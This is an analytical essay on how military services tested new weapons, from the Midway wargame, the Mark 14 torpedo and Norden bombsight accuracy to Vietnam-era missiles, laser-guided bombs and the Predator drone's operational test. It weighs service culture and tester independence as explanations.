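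The war in China taught Japanese naval fliers to attack in large groups, but it gave them no practice in finding enemy carriers, since China had none. Maneuvers in 1939 showed that a few minutes' advantage could decide a carrier battle. Yet Japanese carriers had no scouting squadrons and left most searching to a few floatplanes launched from cruisers, for reasons Wildenberg finds unclear. Japan's training was realistic for attacks, the part of the battle its officers cared about most.

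From May 1 to 4, 1942, the Japanese fleet's commanders rehearsed the Midway operation as a tabletop game aboard the battleship *Yamato*. Rear Admiral Ugaki Matome, the fleet's chief of staff, ran the game and acted as chief umpire. When the officer playing the Americans sent bombers from Midway against the Japanese carriers, an umpire rolled dice and ruled that the bombers had scored nine hits, enough to sink *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Ugaki cut the hits to three, which kept *Akagi* afloat, and *Kaga* reappeared in a later game. A month later, American dive-bombers destroyed both ships.

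Many accounts treat this as a warning that the Japanese ignored. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-006-1* says that the officer playing the Americans did exactly what the real American commander later did, and that the umpire called it impossible. In the Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021), curator Rob Doane is more skeptical. He notes that no records survive and that the story comes from one witness, the pilot Fuchida Mitsuo, who published it in 1951 and made proven errors about other events. Ugaki may also have been right about the dice. The bombers in the game flew from land, and when land-based B-17s attacked the Japanese carriers in the real battle, they hit nothing. The *Iowa* trial two decades earlier had also suggested that such bombers would struggle to hit ships.

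Even if the nine hits were unrealistic, Ugaki's remedy was poor, assuming Fuchida remembered it correctly. An umpire who thinks the rules favor bombers can change them for both sides and replay the attack, much as the Newport staff revised their rules between games. Changing a single result let the game go on without anyone having to plan for the loss of two carriers. A different ruling probably would not have changed the battle. The more serious problem was that Ugaki was judging his own commander's plan.

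### The Mark 14 torpedo

The US Navy tested carriers patiently, but it sent its submarines to war with a torpedo it had barely tested. Live weapons had revealed failures in the 1921 trials, when five of the Navy's 250-pound bombs hit the German cruiser *Frankfurt* and none exploded, while every Army bomb that hit did. Mitchell had also asked for a trial with live torpedoes, but the Navy refused. Johnson later suggested that such a trial might have exposed the torpedo failures of the Second World War, but the editor of his text rejects this in a note because the later warheads were entirely different.

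The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance was responsible for the submarines' main torpedo, the Mark 14. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-008-3* puts the price of a torpedo at about $160,000 in today's money. The bureau had a small budget and could not get nearly enough torpedoes, so it fired few in tests.

The Mark 14 torpedo had three faults. It ran too deep. Its magnetic exploder, meant to go off beneath a ship's keel, often exploded early or not at all. Its contact exploder, meant to go off when the torpedo struck a ship's side, often failed in a square hit. Each fault made the others harder to detect, according to the Naval Submarine League. A torpedo that passed under a ship without exploding might have run too deep or had a bad magnetic exploder, or the captain might have missed. While torpedoes were passing under their targets, few struck a hull squarely enough to reveal the problem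 with the contact exploder.

The bureau at first blamed the captains. Its own tests in October 1941 had suggested that the torpedo ran about four feet too deep, but the bureau did not tell the submarine commands at the time, according to Weapons and Warfare. In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines in Australia, ran his own test without the bureau's approval. His men hung a fishing net in the water at Albany, and the submarine *Skipjack* fired a torpedo set to run at 10 feet. The torpedo cut the net at 25 feet, according to the Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal*.

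The bureau rejected the result because of the test torpedoes' trim (how they balanced in the water). The objection was fair, since a dummy warhead can alter a torpedo's path. Lockwood had the dummy warheads modified and repeated the test, but the torpedoes still ran deep. In August the Navy announced that the Mark 14 ran about 10 feet deeper than its setting.

Combat reports were a poor substitute for tests. According to Defense Media Network's *The Mark 14 Torpedo Scandal*, American submarines in the Pacific fired 1,442 torpedoes in 1942 and claimed 211 sinkings, but Japanese records examined after the war showed only 109. The submarines had used about 13 torpedoes per ship sunk, twice as many as their crews thought. In April 1943 the submarine *Tunney* fired ten torpedoes at three aircraft carriers from short range and hit nothing. In June the Navy ordered crews to disable the magnetic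 exploder, but NavWeaps reports that many captains had long been switching it off once they were out of sight of land. Those captains' reports could have misled anyone trying to work out how often the exploder failed.

Torpedoes now had to strike a ship's side to explode, and many were duds. In August 1943 submarine officers in Hawaii fired three live torpedoes at an underwater cliff, and the third failed to explode. They then dropped dummy warheads fitted with working exploders from 90 feet onto a steel plate, which they hit at about 45 knots, close to the torpedo's speed. Seven out of ten exploders failed in square hits. The Navy corrected the fault in September, 21 months after the United States entered the war.

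Ten drops give only a rough estimate of the failure rate, and any true rate between about 35% and 93% would fit the result. But a fault that large can be discovered in very few trials. If 70% of square hits were duds, three live shots before the war would have had a 97% chance of producing at least one dud (1 − 0.3³). Three torpedoes would have cost less than half a million dollars in today's money. The small budget explains why the bureau tested little, but it is a weak excuse for missing this fault.

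*A New Perspective*, an article in *The Submarine Review*, argues that new information will require a substantial rewriting of the standard story about the bureau. Any revision would still have to account for the torpedo's failures in the net tests and drop tests, which could not be blamed on a captain.

### Scoring the cases on the six predictors

| Predictor | US carriers | British carriers | Japanese carriers | Mark 14 |
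|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity fit | Poor at first, so skeptics asked for evidence | Good for aiming guns, poor for striking | Good for attack, poor for scouting | Good, and the bureau's own product |
| People who report errors | Moffett protected Reeves and tolerated crashes | Little evidence | Ugaki overruled umpires, if Fuchida is right | The bureau blamed captains |
| Testers' rank and independence | High, with several separate bodies | Low, because fliers left for the RAF | Low in the Midway game | Low, because the bureau judged its own work |
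| Trust in operator or system | Crews redesigned the procedures | Little evidence | Little evidence | Trusted the torpedo over its users |
| Realistic trials | Frequent, but at short range | Early, then limited by ships and aircraft | Strong for attack, weak for search | Few live shots |
| Speed against assurance | Years of peacetime trials | Little hurry, little money | Players had little time to study the Midway plan | Saved scarce torpedoes instead of testing them |

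The predictors separate the American carriers from the torpedo very well, partly because the people who scored them knew how both cases turned out. With four cases and six predictors, almost any outcome would find some support in the table. The evidence of a causal role is strongest for independence, because the record shows how it worked. The college, the fleet and the General Board could each stop a bad idea about carriers, while complaints about the torpedo went to the office that had approved it.

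How well a weapon fit the Navy's identity affected how much scrutiny it received, in the direction Rosen's account suggests. Carriers threatened the battleship's place in the Navy, so their supporters had to prove their case each year. The Mark 14 torpedo didn't threaten anyone's role, and few people outside the Bureau of Ordnance had a reason to question it until it failed in war.

### Does culture belong to a navy or a bureau?

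The US Navy's habit of experimenting did not extend to its torpedoes. This suggests that culture can vary within a navy, and that researchers should score the office that tests a weapon as well as the service that owns it. Scoring offices would also provide more cases to compare, although the cases would not be fully independent.

However, the contrast between the two bureaus may have more to do with incentives than with beliefs. Both filled their senior posts with officers who came from the fleet and later returned to it, and both ran government factories. If beliefs about testing came from a career at sea, the two should have behaved alike. But the Bureau of Aeronautics bought most of its aircraft from private companies, so it could reject a bad one without condemning its own work. The Bureau of Ordnance could not do the same with the Mark 14. Lockwood's incentives were different because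 his crews were risking their lives to fire it.

Carrier landings were also easier to test than torpedoes. The whole deck crew sees a failed landing, while a torpedo that fails underwater looks like bad aim. Testing a live torpedo also destroys it, whereas aircraft can fly again after a trial. The German navy had a quite different culture but also went to war with torpedoes that ran too deep and had unreliable magnetic exploders, so part of the problem was probably the weapon itself. Culture better explains why the bureau didn't repeat the net test itself after the first complaints, when it could have.

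### Trials of tactics and verification

Reeves and the Bureau of Ordnance also needed to test different things. Reeves wanted to know how many aircraft a ship could operate and what to do with them. He had no specification to meet, and his trials were closest to validation because they explored what the fleet needed from a carrier. The torpedo's faults called for verification, which meant checking whether a torpedo set to run at 10 feet ran at that depth and exploded when it hit.

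Fleet exercises could not show whether a weapon worked, because umpires decided which weapons hit and how much damage they did. Umpires could credit a torpedo with sinking ships in every Fleet Problem for years, even if it never exploded in real life. Frequent exercises may have made the Navy more confident in the Mark 14 torpedo, since officers got used to planning around a weapon that the exercises assumed would work.

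The predictor about realistic trials therefore combines two habits that a researcher should record separately. The first is exercising against an opponent who can win, and the second is firing the actual weapon at a real target and examining what it did. An exercise with autonomous drones can include the first without the second. If umpires award a kill whenever a drone reaches the target area, commanders learn how many drones to launch but not how often the software picks the wrong vehicle.

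## Did belief in precision weapons lead air forces to test them?

American airmen had an even greater stake in accuracy than the Navy had in its Mark 14 torpedo, because their case for an independent air force depended on accuracy. Belief in precision weapons could lead a service to measure their accuracy carefully or to take it for granted. American airmen did both with the bomber of the Second World War, the air-to-air missile in Vietnam and the laser-guided bomb.

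### Bombing in practice and in combat

The bombsight that American bombers carried in World War II began as a Navy project. In February 1931, the Navy's proving ground at Dahlgren, Virginia, received two prototypes from the engineer Carl Norden. Testers examined the parts on the bench and tested the sight intensively in flight. According to NAVSEA, the Navy's engineering command, they wanted to find deficiencies in a new concept, not to decide whether to accept it. They reported to the Bureau of Ordnance, which later neglected the Mark 14 torpedo. Bombsights were easier to test than torpedoes, however, because practice bombs are cheap and testers can easily see where they land.

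The Navy turned to dive bombing in the 1930s, while the Army's air arm built its doctrine around the Norden bombsight and recorded how accurately its bombardiers hit practice targets. *Daylight Precision Bombing* (Correll, 2008) reports that in 1940 the average Air Corps bombardier missed by 400 feet from 15,000 feet. The best results came in good weather, against huge circles painted on the ground. That year the president of Norden's company said that a 15-foot square was not a very difficult target from 30,000 feet.

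The difference matters because the chance of a hit falls with the square of the average miss. If bombs scatter around the aiming point in a bell-shaped pattern with an average miss of R, the chance that one bomb hits a small target of area A is about

A / (4R²)

For a target 100 feet square, an average miss of 400 feet gives a 1.6% chance, and a miss of 1,200 feet gives 0.17%.

Air Corps planners ignored the advertising. In 1941 they used practice data to estimate that a bomber at 20,000 feet had a 1.2% chance of hitting such a target, so a 90% chance of destroying it would require about 220 bombers. A year later, *A.W.P.D.-42 Requirements for Air Ascendancy* used only combat results, though few existed yet. Average errors in combat had ranged from 390 to 2,890 feet. The report assumed an error of 1,000 feet, about one and a half times the error in target practice, and called precision bombing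 "perfectly feasible" despite guns and fighters. It calculated that attacking a power station at Goldenberg in Germany would take 1,728 bombs, of which about 19 would hit the turbine house.

With this method, a larger error could hardly count as evidence against precision bombing. It increased the number of bombers the country had to buy, and the airmen already wanted more bombers.

In 1943 the Eighth Air Force, which bombed Germany from England, missed by 1,200 feet on average and put 16% of its bombs within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. With that average, a bell-shaped pattern would put about 42% within 1,000 feet, so the average may leave out the bombs that landed farthest from the target. The airmen had also concluded, on what Correll calls very thin evidence, that their new bombers flew too high and fast for fighters to catch. In a raid on Schweinfurt that October, the Eighth lost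 28% of the force.

Accuracy then improved. *An Eighth Air Force Bombardier Looks Back at Operations Analysis* describes the work of analysts who studied the bombing results, and reports that the share of bombs landing within 1,000 feet of the target rose from under 15% in October 1942 to over 60% in October 1944. Some of the improvement came from other changes. Colonel Curtis LeMay had whole formations release their bombs when the best bombardier did, and bombers later flew lower.

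### The Butt Report

British bombers flew mostly at night, and in 1941 their crews gave encouraging accounts when they landed. Churchill was less sure, and a wartime radar scientist recalls on Web of Stories that Churchill asked his scientific adviser, Frederick Lindemann (later Lord Cherwell), to investigate. Lindemann gave the job to David Bensusan-Butt, a civil servant on his staff, who compared the crews' claims with photographs the bombers had taken over their targets in June and July.

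Butt found that only one in three of the aircraft recorded as attacking their targets had come within five miles of them, as War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* recounts. Over Germany's main industrial region, the figure was one in ten. A circle with a five-mile radius covers about 79 square miles, so many of the crews that got that close probably still hit nothing of value. According to Fandom's *Butt Report*, senior air force commanders called the statistics faulty and commissioned another study. Postwar research supported Butt, finding that 49% of the bombs dropped between May 1940 and May 1941 had fallen in open country.

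The RAF responded in part with better navigation equipment. A radio aid called Gee helped in 1942, but its built-in error meant that crews could locate themselves only to within a diamond three to four miles long, according to the Government of Canada's history of its bomber squadrons. The RAF also attacked targets that were harder to miss, and from 1942 on, 56% of Bomber Command's sorties were against cities. Butt had shown that crews could not find a factory at night, but this was a reason to bomb cities only for people who already believed that bombing could win the war, as Legro found that RAF officers did.

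### Did precision come before the moral rule?

Goddard and Larkin (2023), in *The most humane of all weapons*, argue that American airmen favored precision bombing first and defended it as humane afterward. Most scholars assume instead that moral pressure pushed airmen toward it. Goddard and Larkin coded 79 articles from the *New York Times* and law journals published between 1922 and 1935. From 1925 on, moral arguments split almost evenly between writers who wanted bombers to spare civilians and writers, including General William Mitchell, who thought that attacking civilians was humane because it would shorten wars or deter them. Army and Navy officers who wanted to keep aviation under their control tended to argue for sparing civilians.

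In the 1930s the instructors later known as the "bomber mafia" worked out a plan at the Air Corps Tactical School in Alabama to cripple an enemy by destroying a few vital industries. The plan gave airmen a mission of their own that still supported the Army, and the B-17 bomber and the Norden bombsight made it look feasible. Major Harold George told a federal commission in 1934 that industry was a better target than civilians because hitting it would get better results, not because of any "precept of humanity". Airmen later adopted their critics' moral language, and General Henry Arnold called the bomber, properly used, "the most humane of all weapons".

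Goddard and Larkin conclude that the commitment to precision helped establish the rule about civilians as the standard for judging air power. Their coded sample ends in 1935, just as the debate was turning, so the evidence for how it ended comes from selected lectures, letters and press reports. Stronger evidence comes from the conduct of American commanders, who kept flying daylight raids despite heavy losses and resisted joining British attacks on morale, which General Carl Spaatz thought would leave his force "tarred".

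This commitment gave way in Japan, where clouds and winds of up to 250 miles per hour disrupted precision raids. In January 1945 LeMay replaced Haywood Hansell, a former Tactical School instructor who had stuck to precision bombing. On March 9 LeMay's bombers burned about a quarter of Tokyo and killed about 84,000 people by Correll's figure, but officials still described the targets as industrial.

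Goddard and Larkin also argue that airmen redefined sparing civilians as using precise equipment and procedures, whatever happened to the people nearby. An air force that accepts this definition will measure how far weapons land from the aiming point and has no need to count civilian deaths.

People from outside the air force led the main study of the bombing's results. The Secretary of War established the United States Strategic Bombing Survey in November 1944, on President Roosevelt's directive and under civilian leadership, according to its *Summary Report (European War)* (1945). Its staff judged Allied air power decisive in Western Europe. Even so, Spaatz supposedly refused to read the report, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Long Arm of the US Strategic Bombing Survey* (2008).

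### Air-to-air missiles over Vietnam

In the 1950s the US Air Force and Navy both wanted missiles that could destroy Soviet bombers at night, in bad weather and from beyond visual range. The Navy designed its F-4 fighter around one such missile, the radar-guided Sparrow, and left out a gun. The Air Force bought the F-4 too. The missile suited Navy officers who worried about bombers attacking their carriers. It also suited Air Force leaders, whose doctrine gave little weight to fighting other aircraft, according to *The Phantom Menace* (Hankins, 2013). Over North Vietnam, F-4 crews from both services met small, agile Soviet-built MiG fighters.

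Most of the combat figures below come from *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks* (Watts, 2007). Watts flew in F-4s over North Vietnam.

| Missile | Firings | Kills | Kills per firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sidewinder, Taiwan, 1958 | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| Sparrow, 1965–68 | 331 | 26 | 7.9% |
| Sparrow, 1971–73 | 281 | 30 | 10.7% |
| Air Force Falcon, Vietnam | 61 | 5 | 8.2% |
| Navy Sidewinder, 1972 | about 50 | 23 | 46% |

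Taiwan's early success with the heat-seeking Sidewinder was encouraging but proved little, since four hits in six shots are consistent with a true hit rate anywhere from about 22% to 96%. Evidence from formal tests is harder to find. In the online discussion *AIM-7 Sparrow*, a contributor who had not seen the test reports quotes the historian Marshall Michel's figure of a 71% success rate for the Sparrow in tests. If the figure is right, the missile succeeded seven or eight times as often in tests as in combat.

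The Sparrow missile's kill rate was low for several reasons. The F-4's designers had built its radar to find bombers at 40,000 feet, so MiG pilots could hide by flying low. Between 1965 and 1968, crews fired more than a third of their Sparrows outside the missile's working limits, which they had trouble judging in a hard turn. Because crews expected failures, they also began firing two or four Sparrows at one MiG, which lowered the kill rate per missile. From 1971 to 1973 about two thirds of the Sparrows malfunctioned, so the kill rate would have been only about 34% even if every working missile had hit.

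Another explanation is the operating limits. For much of the war, crews usually had to identify a target by eye before firing. *Against the MiGs in Vietnam* quotes General William Momyer, who commanded the Air Force's operations there, as saying that this requirement gave up the advantage of detecting a MiG 30 to 35 miles away. By the time a crew could see the MiG, it was often too close for a good shot.

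The limit was sound because most F-4s could not tell a friendly aircraft from a MiG on radar. Watts describes a crew whose radar had locked onto a target that controllers had declared hostile. The pilot insisted on looking first and found Navy F-4s. In 1972 the Air Force fitted about eight aircraft with equipment that could identify MiGs by their radio signals, and relaxed the rule for those crews. The restriction followed the evidence fairly closely. It does not explain the malfunctions, and crews also missed most of their short-range shots.

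### What the Ault Report found

Between October 1967 and October 1968, Navy F-4 crews shot down three MiGs and lost six of their own aircraft. During that period, Admiral Thomas Moorer, the head of the Navy, ordered an investigation under Captain Frank Ault. The Naval Air Systems Command's *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* (1969), usually called the Ault Report, estimated that about one in ten missile firings would produce a kill.

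Earlier reviewers had each looked at one part of the problem, such as training or production, and the same recommendations kept recurring. Ault instead followed the missile from the factory to combat. Five teams asked whether industry built it to specification, whether depots delivered it in good condition, whether carriers launched it ready to fire, whether crews understood it, and whether repair shops returned it in working order. Ault also brought together more than 200 people from industry and the fleet for a week, and they listed slightly over 200 problems. During the review, the Navy fired 12 more Sparrows in combat without a kill.

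According to Watts's summary of the findings, manufacturers often did the minimum. Sailors handled missiles as roughly as ordinary bombs, and dents and scrapes were common. Many crews fired their first missile in combat. Nobody had verified the missile's limits for hard-turning fights, in which the Sparrow's minimum and maximum ranges could be as little as 500 feet apart. The Navy had also never properly checked that the aircraft, its fire controls and the missile worked together, although each could have passed a test on its own.

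Ault made 242 recommendations, estimated to cost up to half a billion dollars. The most famous led to the Navy Fighter Weapons School, or Topgun, which trained crews against aircraft that resembled MiGs. By mid-1972 it had more than 200 graduates. In the year from January 1972, Navy fighter crews shot down 24 MiGs and lost two aircraft. If the odds in a fight had not changed since 1968, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 800 times.

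### Training or equipment?

The usual account is that the Navy improved its crews' training while the Air Force tried to improve its equipment. *All the Missiles Work* (Fino 2015) studies the Air Force side. The title refers to senior leaders' belief that the missiles worked, which they held despite failures in combat. In 1967, a few relatively junior officers under Colonel Frederick Blesse at Da Nang got an external gun onto the F-4. The Air Force later bought a version with a built-in gun.

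The contrast between the services is less sharp than it sounds. Aircrew training was only one of 14 headings in Ault's conclusions, and most of the others concerned design, production, maintenance and supply. The Navy also changed its equipment. Its crews had largely given up on the Sparrow by 1972, and 23 of their 24 kills came from a newer Sidewinder. Air Force fighters could not fire even an earlier Navy version of the Sidewinder. The Air Force, meanwhile, relied on a handful of experienced crews to use its new identification equipment. Watts still gives Topgun most of the credit for the Navy's improvement. That is plausible, but the Navy changed its training and its missiles in the same few years, so the results cannot show how much each contributed.

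The Air Force was right that the Sparrow missile could work, but expected it to do so about twenty years too early. After engineers replaced its fragile vacuum tubes with solid-state electronics, the Sparrow had a 51% hit rate in the 1991 Gulf War, according to the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments' *Why America’s Mighty Military Doesn’t Always Dominate the Battlefield*.

### Outsiders build a better bomb

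The Sidewinder missile and the laser-guided bomb both began with people outside the mainstream of weapons development. A small team at a Navy laboratory in California developed the Sidewinder despite orders to work only on unguided weapons, and Navy officials tried several times to cancel it. The team's leader, William McLean, kept the missile simple so that the Navy could afford practice shots.

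Army engineers in Alabama did the early work on laser guidance between 1962 and 1965. One aircraft would shine a laser on the target, and a sensor on the bomb would steer toward the reflected light. The engineers shared their work with Colonel Joe Davis at an Air Force base in Florida, where almost no one else thought it would work. The Air Force then had two companies compete. Autonetics dropped four bombs, and its best two landed 24 and 52 feet from the target. Texas Instruments had a cheaper design and could afford eight drops. Its accuracy improved over the eight drops, four of which landed within 10 to 27 feet of the target, and it won the competition.

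The Air Force tried the laser-guided bomb in combat from May to August 1968. Crews dropped 76 on the southernmost part of North Vietnam, and more than half hit the target directly. In 1969 they dropped 1,601 of the larger version and scored direct hits with 61%. Half of the ordinary bombs that pilots aimed at heavily defended targets farther north had landed more than 500 feet away. This comparison somewhat overstates the laser-guided bomb's advantage, because the aircraft holding the laser had to circle the target in clear air, which would have been too dangerous near Hanoi.

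In 1972 the Air Force received six pods that let an aircraft keep the laser on target while it maneuvered. The pods made it possible to attack targets in the most dangerous areas, including the Thanh Hoa bridge, which carried most supplies south from Hanoi. American aircraft had flown about 870 sorties against the bridge between 1965 and 1968, and lost 11 planes without bringing down a span. On April 27, 1972, clouds ruled out laser guidance, and five television-guided bombs closed the bridge but did not bring down a span. Fourteen F-4s returned in clear weather on May 13 with 24 laser-guided bombs and 48 unguided ones. They knocked one end of the bridge off its support and closed it to trains for the rest of the year.

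The strike is good evidence that guided bombs could destroy a target that had survived years of attacks, but comparing 870 sorties with 14 overstates the effect of laser guidance. The 1972 bombs weighed 2,000 or 3,000 pounds, while the first attackers in 1965 used 750-pound bombs and missiles with 250-pound warheads. The count of 14 also leaves out escorts and the later raids that were needed because the North Vietnamese soon had trucks crossing again.

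### Why the Air Force neglected a bomb that worked

After the Vietnam War, the Air Force improved the laser-guided bomb slowly and planned little around it. General John Vogt had depended on the weapon in Vietnam, but when he took command in Europe he stressed that darkness and bad weather would make it useless there for most of the year. His concern was reasonable, but the Air Force did not discover until the late 1980s that humid European air weakened laser light more than the air over Vietnam had. Crews could not practice with live laser-guided bombs in central Europe, which helped hide the problem.

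Watts attributes much of the neglect to fighter pilots, who took pride in their skill at dive bombing. The F-16, a fighter with a bombing computer, let them keep that role. On practice ranges it dropped unguided bombs so accurately that many officers considered guided ones an unnecessary expense.

Those results depended on releasing the bombs at low altitude. In a 45-degree dive, an aiming error of five thousandths of the distance to the target makes a bomb miss by about 25 feet if released at 3,500 feet, but by about 70 feet if released at 10,000 feet. To stay above gunfire, pilots over Iraq in 1991 released bombs from much higher than in training, and they missed by more. The painted circles of 1940 had misled people in the same way. The Air Force finally made guided weapons the core of its bombing after the 1991 war. Watts sees signs of resistance to them among Navy attack pilots as late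 as 2001.

Cruise missiles threatened the pilot's role more directly, because nobody had to fly to the target. In the 1970s civilian officials were among their main sponsors. Air Force leaders feared that the air-launched version would weaken the case for the B-1 bomber. President Carter canceled the B-1 in 1977 and relied on cruise missiles instead. Conventional versions were first used in combat in 1991. By then the Navy's Tomahawk and its Air Force counterpart were useful to pilots too, since planners could send them against heavily defended targets before risking crews. Their high price kept them rare. By Watts's count, they made up about 3% of the guided weapons that American air and naval forces used in four campaigns between 1991 and 2003.

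### Did a good fit reduce scrutiny?

The Air Corps measured its bombing accuracy for years, so a good fit with a service's identity did not prevent testing. That fit had more influence on what officers did with the results. They used poor accuracy to argue for more bombers, while excellent results with laser-guided bombs changed little for almost two decades. The Air Force tested the laser-guided bomb fairly, without adding trials to obstruct it, and then set the results aside. In the late 1980s the Air Force and Navy both successfully tested bomb kits with inertial guidance, which works through cloud, but ignored them until after the Gulf War.

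Watts offers a rival explanation, that the task determined whether crews accepted guided weapons. An unguided weapon has almost no chance against a submerged submarine and little against a distant bomber at night, so the crews who fought them put up with bad guided weapons until better ones arrived. A bridge doesn't move, so pilots could keep believing that a skilled enough dive would hit it. In this account, culture matters mainly when the task leaves a choice between guided and unguided weapons. Watts also concedes that he cannot fully explain the Air Force's neglect beyond resistance to change, which makes culture partly a label for whatever the other causes don't explain.

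The evidence came from both outsiders and insiders. Butt was a civil servant and civilians led the bombing survey, but Ault worked for the command that bought the Navy's missiles. It may have helped Ault that everyone could see the failures. A pilot can see that he has missed a MiG, and an admiral can count kills and losses every month. By contrast, a crew bombing in darkness sees fires below and reports success. The RAF's own bombers had taken the photographs that proved otherwise, but the prime minister's adviser, not the RAF, had someone compare them with the crews' claims.

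## How did the US services test and limit drones?

Drones changed the pilot's job more than guided bombs did, because they took the pilot out of the aircraft. If identity fit determines how a service treats a weapon, an air force led by pilots should have resisted drones and demanded a lot of proof that they worked. A crew on the ground flies the best-known American drones, the Predator and its larger successor the Reaper, and decides when to fire, so they are not autonomous weapons. But the services still had to decide how much of the flying to hand over to software. Pentagon testers left a detailed account of the Predator's main operational test.

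### Why the United States bought large, expensive drones

Schneider and Macdonald (2025), in *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, ask why a service of pilots led the adoption of drones, and why the United States owns so many costly remotely piloted aircraft and so few cheap unmanned weapons. They count mines, torpedoes and missiles as unmanned, so their history begins long before the Predator. They trace decisions through documents and interviews, looking for what influenced each one. In a review of the book, Rhodes praises the depth of this research, which included interviews with former senior Pentagon officials such as William Perry and Robert Work.

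Schneider and Macdonald find two common explanations inadequate. Better technology made drones possible, but it does not explain why the Air Force led the way or why American mines changed so little. Money matters too, but officials spend it only after choosing what to buy.

At the book's Hoover Institution launch, Schneider called service identity the main reason the United States buys some weapons and not others. Two beliefs also mattered. One was that the right technology produces sudden, large gains in military power. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's small Office of Net Assessment, spread this idea by teaching officers and scholars who later gained influence. The other was that Americans support a war only while few of their soldiers die. Macdonald thinks officers held the second belief more deeply because they learned it in Vietnam, not from a course. It may also be wrong. Schneider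 said at the launch that Americans mind casualties mostly when they expect to lose a war or don't believe in it.

The wars after 2001 favored aircraft that could watch one place for hours and strike without risking a crew. The Air Force could accept these aircraft because, like the ones it already valued, they had a pilot in control. Cheaper weapons had less powerful backers. Small drones like those in Ukraine suit infantry and artillery units, but Schneider thinks the Army was unsure what role it would play in a war with China. The Marines were more interested, but their budget depends on the Navy. In the Navy, carrier, surface and submarine officers compete with one another, and unmanned weapons had no powerful backer among them. The Navy planned an armed drone that would fly from carriers, then turned the project into a drone that refuels other aircraft.

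Reviewers of *The Hand Behind Unmanned* doubt parts of this explanation. Hutto finds the causal process somewhat ambiguous, because the book credits mainly persuasive individuals while its evidence often shows wars forcing the choices. Rhodes wanted more on operational demand. The Predator was not especially advanced, but it could stay in the air longer than a pilot could regularly sustain. Coventry (2026) objects that the book almost ignores the CIA, which pioneered the Predator. The CIA would have made a good comparison because it is not a military service and has no corps of fighter pilots to protect.

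The book's theory also risks being circular. The book says that pilots' identity made the Air Force wary of drones. By Hutto's account, it also says that the Air Force's insecurity as an independent service made it take on drone missions. Together, these traits could explain almost any amount of spending on drones. The theory is easier to test when it predicts which drones a service will favor. Schneider expects the Air Force to prefer unmanned fighters that work under a pilot's direction. Its current program for drones that accompany piloted fighters fits this expectation, but the program existed before she stated it in 2025.

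### Did pilots really resist drones?

Thomas Ehrhard compared the services' drone programs in a 2000 doctoral dissertation and later wrote *Air Force UAVs* (2010), a history of the Air Force's own programs that goes back to the 1950s, when much of the work was secret. According to *The Big UAV Lie, Demolished* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, he found that the Air Force supplied two thirds of the money for drones, which contradicts the common story that fighter pilots blocked them. Ehrhard was an assistant to the Air Force's chief of staff, and an Air Force Association institute published the history, so both had an interest in this conclusion. Still, the spending is hard to reconcile with general hostility to drones.

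However, a service can pay for many drone prototypes and put few into regular use. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Ehrhard told an audience interest in drones had been "a cyclical phenomenon", with periods of enthusiasm followed by decline.

Grant (2020), in *Military Innovation in the Third Age of U.S. Unmanned Aviation, 1991–2015*, examined five Air Force and five Navy programs, ranging from the simple Pioneer to stealthy combat drones. Grant, an Air Force officer, asked why the services had adopted mostly simple drones when they had the money and technology for better ones. He found that a program generally succeeded when it had steady funding and solved a military problem that existing weapons did not. Ideas and beliefs affected its chances but did not decide them alone, and culture was "not monolithic".

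Grant's result weakens the claim that service identity matters most, but identity is difficult to separate from need, because officers decide what counts as an unsolved problem. An admiral who thinks piloted jets can do the job will see no need for a combat drone, and the records will then show that the drone failed for lack of need. Both studies explain what the services bought, so neither directly shows how carefully they tested it.

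### The Predator's operational test

The Predator began in 1994 as an Advanced Concept Technology Demonstration, a type of project that gives military users a working prototype before a formal program exists. Early aircraft flew reconnaissance missions over the Balkans. The demonstration ended in 1996, and the command that had represented its users judged the Predator useful enough to justify buying more. The Air Force took it over and wrote formal requirements in July 1997. AccessWDUN, a news site, later reported that this process had skipped much of the usual testing.

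The Predator underwent operational testing in October 2000 at an airfield in Nevada. By the time DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, described the results in its annual report, the Air Force had already bought all 12 systems it planned to own, each with four aircraft and a ground station. The test used one system and 58 people. Crews flew two missions to test specific tasks, such as search and rescue, and then spent seven days trying to keep a Predator continuously over a simulated battlefield.

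DOT&E's *Annual Report FY2001* (2002) found the Predator "not operationally effective or suitable". A system is effective if it can do its missions, and suitable if a unit can keep it working and use it in the field.

| What the Air Force needed | What the test found |
|---|---|
| Coverage 75% of the time at a range of 400 nautical miles | An estimated 60%, using a handover procedure that a commander restricted soon afterward |
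| Accurate target locations | Errors about twice as large as the requirement allowed |
| Flights of at least 20 hours | Preventive maintenance due every 19.4 hours on average |
| Flight through moderate icing | No flights with the de-icing wings, because of a safety problem |
| Seven critical links to other systems | Three certified |

Over a 168-hour week, 75% coverage is 126 hours and 60% is about 101, so the shortfall would have left commanders without pictures for about 25 more hours. Testers also recorded 16 critical deficiencies, many of them in how well the controls suited their users. Assessments between 1995 and 2000 had already identified several of the main faults.

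The test was fairly undemanding. It used ranges where the crews regularly trained, so little surprised them. According to the researchers' summary of Air Combat Command's *RQ-1 Predator Operational Test and Evaluation (OT&E) Test Support Plan* (2000), planners left out enemy threats because the Predator had no settled tactics for dealing with them.

Bad weather grounded the aircraft three times, and losing a day of range time helped cut flying hours to nearly half the planned number. Nobody asked strike crews or planners whether the pictures were useful. DOT&E still considered the test adequate to support its conclusions.

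The Air Force's own test center saw the same flights and agreed about the faults, but rated the Predator suitable and "effective, but not without limitations and difficulties." The two offices were answering somewhat different questions. DOT&E compared the aircraft with the written requirements, while commanders' continued requests for it suggested that it met a real need. DOT&E was not unusually hard on the Air Force. Aviation Week's *Report calls Army Shadow TUAV 'not operationally suitable'* covers a similar verdict on an Army drone a year later. In fiscal 2004, DOT&E judged seven of 14 systems unsuitable but only two ineffective, so the Predator's failure on effectiveness was more unusual than its failure on suitability.

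### Into combat anyway

DOT&E sent its full Predator report to Congress in September 2001. The next month, the Predator flew in the war in Afghanistan carrying Hellfire missiles. Whittle (2011) traces the effort to arm it back to the spring of 1999. DOT&E had no part in evaluating the armed version. The Air Force called its missile trials "experimental only", and DOT&E had received no results from them by the time of its annual report.

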